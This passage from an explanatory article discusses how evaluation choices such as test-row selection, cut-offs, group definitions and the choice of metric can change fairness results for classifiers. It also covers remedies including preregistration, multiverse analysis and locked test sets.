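A program can also select favourable results automatically. Schelter and colleagues found that the code for Friedler and colleagues' influential benchmark did this by choosing the fairness methods' settings based on their results on the test rows.

An invented example shows how large the effect could be. A third of German Credit gives 333 test borrowers, so an accuracy near 75 percent has a standard error of 2.37 points. Suppose ten settings are equally good, and their measured accuracies have a correlation of 0.8 because they share test rows. The best setting would then beat the average by 2.37 × √0.2 × 1.54 = 1.6 points by chance.

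Only the fairness methods could benefit from this selection, so the benchmark may understate how much mitigation reduces accuracy. Schelter and colleagues' experiments did not measure how much the error had changed the published results.

### The cut-off

The choice of cut-off can determine whether a method seems to help or harm. In the Adult example from the first section, the unmitigated model had a demographic parity difference of 0.40 at the lower cut-off and 0.24 at the default of 0.5, but its equalized odds difference was larger at the default. A researcher who wanted the baseline to look bad could therefore report demographic parity at the lower cut-off or equalized odds at the default.

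The paper behind that example also tested a method that hides people's group by making the model's internal representations follow the same distribution in every group. The table gives the equalized odds difference of both models, averaged over three seeds. The tuned cut-off maximizes the true positive rate minus the false positive rate on validation data. In every dataset, the researchers removed half of the positive cases from the group with the lower base rate.

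| Dataset | Unmitigated, tuned cut-off | Mitigated, tuned cut-off | Unmitigated, 0.5 | Mitigated, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.06 |
| Dutch census | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.06 | 0.22 |
| Communities and Crime | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.19 |
| Taiwan credit default | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| COMPAS | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.05 |

On Adult, mitigation raises the difference by 0.12 at the tuned cut-off and lowers it by 0.33 at the default. The direction of the effect also depends on the cut-off for Communities and Crime and, by a very small margin, for the Taiwanese data. Both cut-offs are common choices, so two researchers could honestly reach opposite conclusions about the same method.

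*Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* attributes the gain on Adult at the default cut-off to the small number of positive predictions. The mitigated model was right 78 percent of the time, about as often as a model that predicted a low income for everybody. A model that makes so few positive predictions has true and false positive rates close to zero in every group, so there is almost no gap between groups. A reader could spot the problem if the paper also gave the share of people with a positive prediction.

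### One model with 28 scores

A researcher can also keep the model and its cut-off fixed and change only how they measure its fairness. In *One Model Many Scores*, Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2024) tested how much this can change the fairness score. They adapted multiverse analysis, a method from psychology in which researchers list the options at each step, run every combination and report all the results.

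The task, from Folktables, was to predict which people under 65 with incomes below $30,000 had public health insurance. The fairness measure was the equalized odds difference by race.

| Stage | Decision | Number of options |
|---|---|---|
| Building the model | Leave out race, sex, both or neither | 4 |
| | Drop some racial groups from the training data | 5 |
| | Scale numerical columns | 2 |
| | Divide age into bands | 4 |
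| | Divide income into bands | 4 |
| | Encode ordered categories as numbers or separate columns | 2 |
| | Type of model | 4 |
| | Balance the split by label, race, both or neither | 4 |
| | Cut-off | 3 |
| Evaluating the model | Compare White people with everyone else, or all groups separately | 2 |
| | Keep or remove the dropped groups in the test data | 2 |
| | Test on everyone or on one of six subsets | 7 |

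The first nine decisions give 61,440 models and the last three give 28 evaluations of each, for a total of 1,720,320 fairness scores. Under one fixed evaluation, the models' scores covered the whole range from 0 to 1. Accuracy correlated only weakly with the fairness score (0.19), so it was a poor guide to a model's fairness.

The method of balancing the split accounted for 37.5 percent of the variance in the fairness score, and its interaction with the cut-off accounted for another 31.3 percent. Five repetitions with different seeds gave similar results.

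Changing only the evaluation could move a single model's score almost as far. For 94.5 percent of the models, the highest and lowest of the 28 scores differed by at least 0.9. One model with a typical amount of variation scored 0.638 when Simson and colleagues compared all groups on the full test set, and 0, the best possible score, under a different evaluation.

Very small groups probably explain much of this range. When the evaluation compares all groups separately, the score is the largest gap between any two of them. The smallest group contains only about one person in 10,000. If only one member of that group in the test set has public insurance, the group's true positive rate must be 0 or 1. Testing on a single region makes the groups even smaller. A score of exactly 0 is also suspicious, because two large groups would almost never have identical error rates. It may mean that very few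 people, or only one group, remained in the comparison.

The experiment therefore shows how easily someone could manipulate this score, but it is weaker evidence of how much careful researchers would disagree. A minimum group size would rule out many of the extreme scores. Simson and colleagues caution that they studied only one task and that other decisions may matter more elsewhere.

### Deliberate selection and ordinary flexibility

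Meding and Hagendorff (2023), in *Fairness Hacking*, investigated how someone could use fairness measures to conceal an unfair algorithm. Simson describes one version, in which a person calculates many measures and reports only the most favourable. By default, the FairPrep software calculates 22 measures that compare two groups. Simson distinguishes fairness hacking, which leaves the model unchanged, from d-hacking, which involves choosing a different model. Black and colleagues use their term, d-hacking, for accidental as well as deliberate selection.

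There is little evidence that people do this deliberately. Black et al. and Simson et al. show that it would work, but neither paper documents a company or researcher who did it. Simson et al. took their options from practices they had seen in published papers, which they chose not to name. Researchers rarely report how many other results they discarded, so deliberate selection would be hard to detect even if it were common.

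There is much better evidence that honest researchers make different choices than that researchers try to deceive. Nine papers prepared the Bank Marketing dataset in seven ways, as the previous section described. The code that selected on test rows in Friedler and colleagues' benchmark was public, which suggests a mistake rather than an attempt to deceive.

More direct evidence comes from psychology and sociology, where researchers have given many analysts the same data and question. In one study that Simson cites, 61 analysts examined whether football players with dark skin receive more red cards. Their odds ratios ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, where 1 means no difference. In another, 73 teams tested whether immigration reduces support for social policies. About 17 percent of their models showed a significant positive effect, 25 percent a significant negative one and 58 percent no clear effect.

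The analysts could reach such different answers without hiding anything. But if researchers mainly publish the results in which mitigation works, the published record will overstate its benefits, and this can happen without anyone acting in bad faith.

### The burden of proof in discrimination law

Black and colleagues base a legal argument on US disparate impact law, which covers neutral practices that disadvantage a protected group without adequate justification. A plaintiff must first show a disparity, and courts examine whether the plaintiff chose a suitable comparison group, whether the disparity is large and statistically significant, and whether the defendant's policy caused it. The Supreme Court has declined to set a fixed statistical threshold.

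These requirements protect companies from claims that rest on chance or a convenient comparison. Black and colleagues argue that companies should face comparable scrutiny when they claim their own models are fair, since those claims can have the same flaws.

A plaintiff must show that chance is an unlikely explanation for a disparity, but the company would need a different kind of evidence. It cannot prove fairness by showing that a disparity is statistically insignificant, because almost any disparity is insignificant in a small enough test set.

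Suppose a company tests a model on 200 German Credit borrowers and finds a gap of 0.8 points in approval rates between the groups coded as men and women. At an overall approval rate of 75 percent, the standard error of the gap is 6.6 points, so the true gap could plausibly be almost 14 points. To support a claim that the model approves both groups at similar rates, the company would need a test precise enough to rule out any gap large enough to matter.

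Some of the legal background has changed since 2024. Black and colleagues were responding partly to President Biden's executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. In 2026, the CFPB also removed disparate impact liability from its credit regulations. These changes make US regulators less likely to demand such evidence from lenders, but do not affect the statistical argument for asking for it.

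### Fixing the analysis in advance

Black and colleagues suggest that companies register their fairness tests before running them and record every analysis, including exploratory ones. For a mitigation paper, the registered plan could name the dataset version, the groups and their minimum size, the measures, the rule for choosing the cut-off and the number of splits.

Registering an analysis plan in advance takes almost no computing time, but it works less well on familiar public data. Someone who has used Adult for years may already know which choices favour a method and can write the plan around them. Black and colleagues acknowledge that advance registration has important limitations outside controlled experiments.

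A plan can also turn out to be wrong. Narla excluded groups with fewer than 30 people only after seeing that his first results depended on them. The change was sensible, and he could still have made it under a registered plan. Readers could then have seen which results came before and after the change.

A record of every run also allows a simple correction for the number of runs. In the example at the start of this section, a researcher who tried ten seeds could divide the 2.5 percent chance of a false alarm by ten. The best gain would then have to exceed 0.084, instead of 0.059, to count as significant.

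Confidence intervals are useful but do not correct for selection. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) criticises the usual comparison of a single value with a fixed threshold, and proposes a general statistical test for measures computed from counts of correct and incorrect predictions. But if a researcher reports only the best of ten seeds, an ordinary interval will still be centred on an inflated gain.

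### Reporting every combination

A multiverse analysis makes selective reporting harder because readers see all the results. Its main drawback is computing time, since every extra decision multiplies the number of models. Simson and colleagues found that a random 1 percent of their models, about 614, was enough to identify the most important decisions but much less reliable for ranking the minor ones. Running 28 evaluations of one finished model takes even less computing time because it requires no retraining.

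A stronger objection is that the analysis gives unreasonable choices the same weight as reasonable ones. Simson and colleagues strongly discourage dropping racial groups, yet four of their five options for the training data do so. Of the 28 evaluations, 24 use only a subset of the test population, and two include everyone from every group. The average of all 1,720,320 scores, 0.339, has no useful interpretation, because adding more subsets to the list would change it without changing any model.

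Simson replies that a multiverse should contain only plausible combinations, though he accepts that choosing them involves judgement. Agreeing on a precise question first could help. According to a reanalysis of the red card study that he cites, the results vary less once analysts specify exactly what they are trying to estimate. For a fairness test, analysts would specify the population, the groups and the decision before listing any options.

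Unreasonable options can still be worth running if the aim is to find out how easily someone could manipulate a score. The range then matters more than the average, and the report should show which options produced the extremes. A multiverse would also make it very easy to search for the most flattering evaluation, and Simson and colleagues warn against using it that way.

### A locked test set

FairPrep keeps the test rows away from the user's code, so the user can't choose a model by its test results. It trains the candidate models on one part of the data and scores them on a validation set. The user then picks one model, and FairPrep evaluates only that model on the test set.

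Small datasets can leave too few people for validation to compare models' fairness reliably. FairPrep's German Credit experiment used 100 borrowers for validation. On average, such a set would contain about 11 creditworthy people aged 25 or under and 59 older ones. If both groups had a true positive rate of 0.8, the measured gap between them would have a standard error of 0.13, so picking the model with the smallest validation gap would be close to picking at random. Cross-validation within the training data uses the borrowers more efficiently but takes more computing time.

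FairPrep's isolation of the test set also depends on the researcher's cooperation. The labels in German Credit, Adult and COMPAS are public, and anyone can run FairPrep again with a new seed and keep the best result. For lenders, Black and colleagues propose that a regulator test models on a hypothetical population that the company has not seen. Hidden test sets lose their value if companies can submit many models and learn from the scores, so the regulator would have to replace the data regularly or use several sets.
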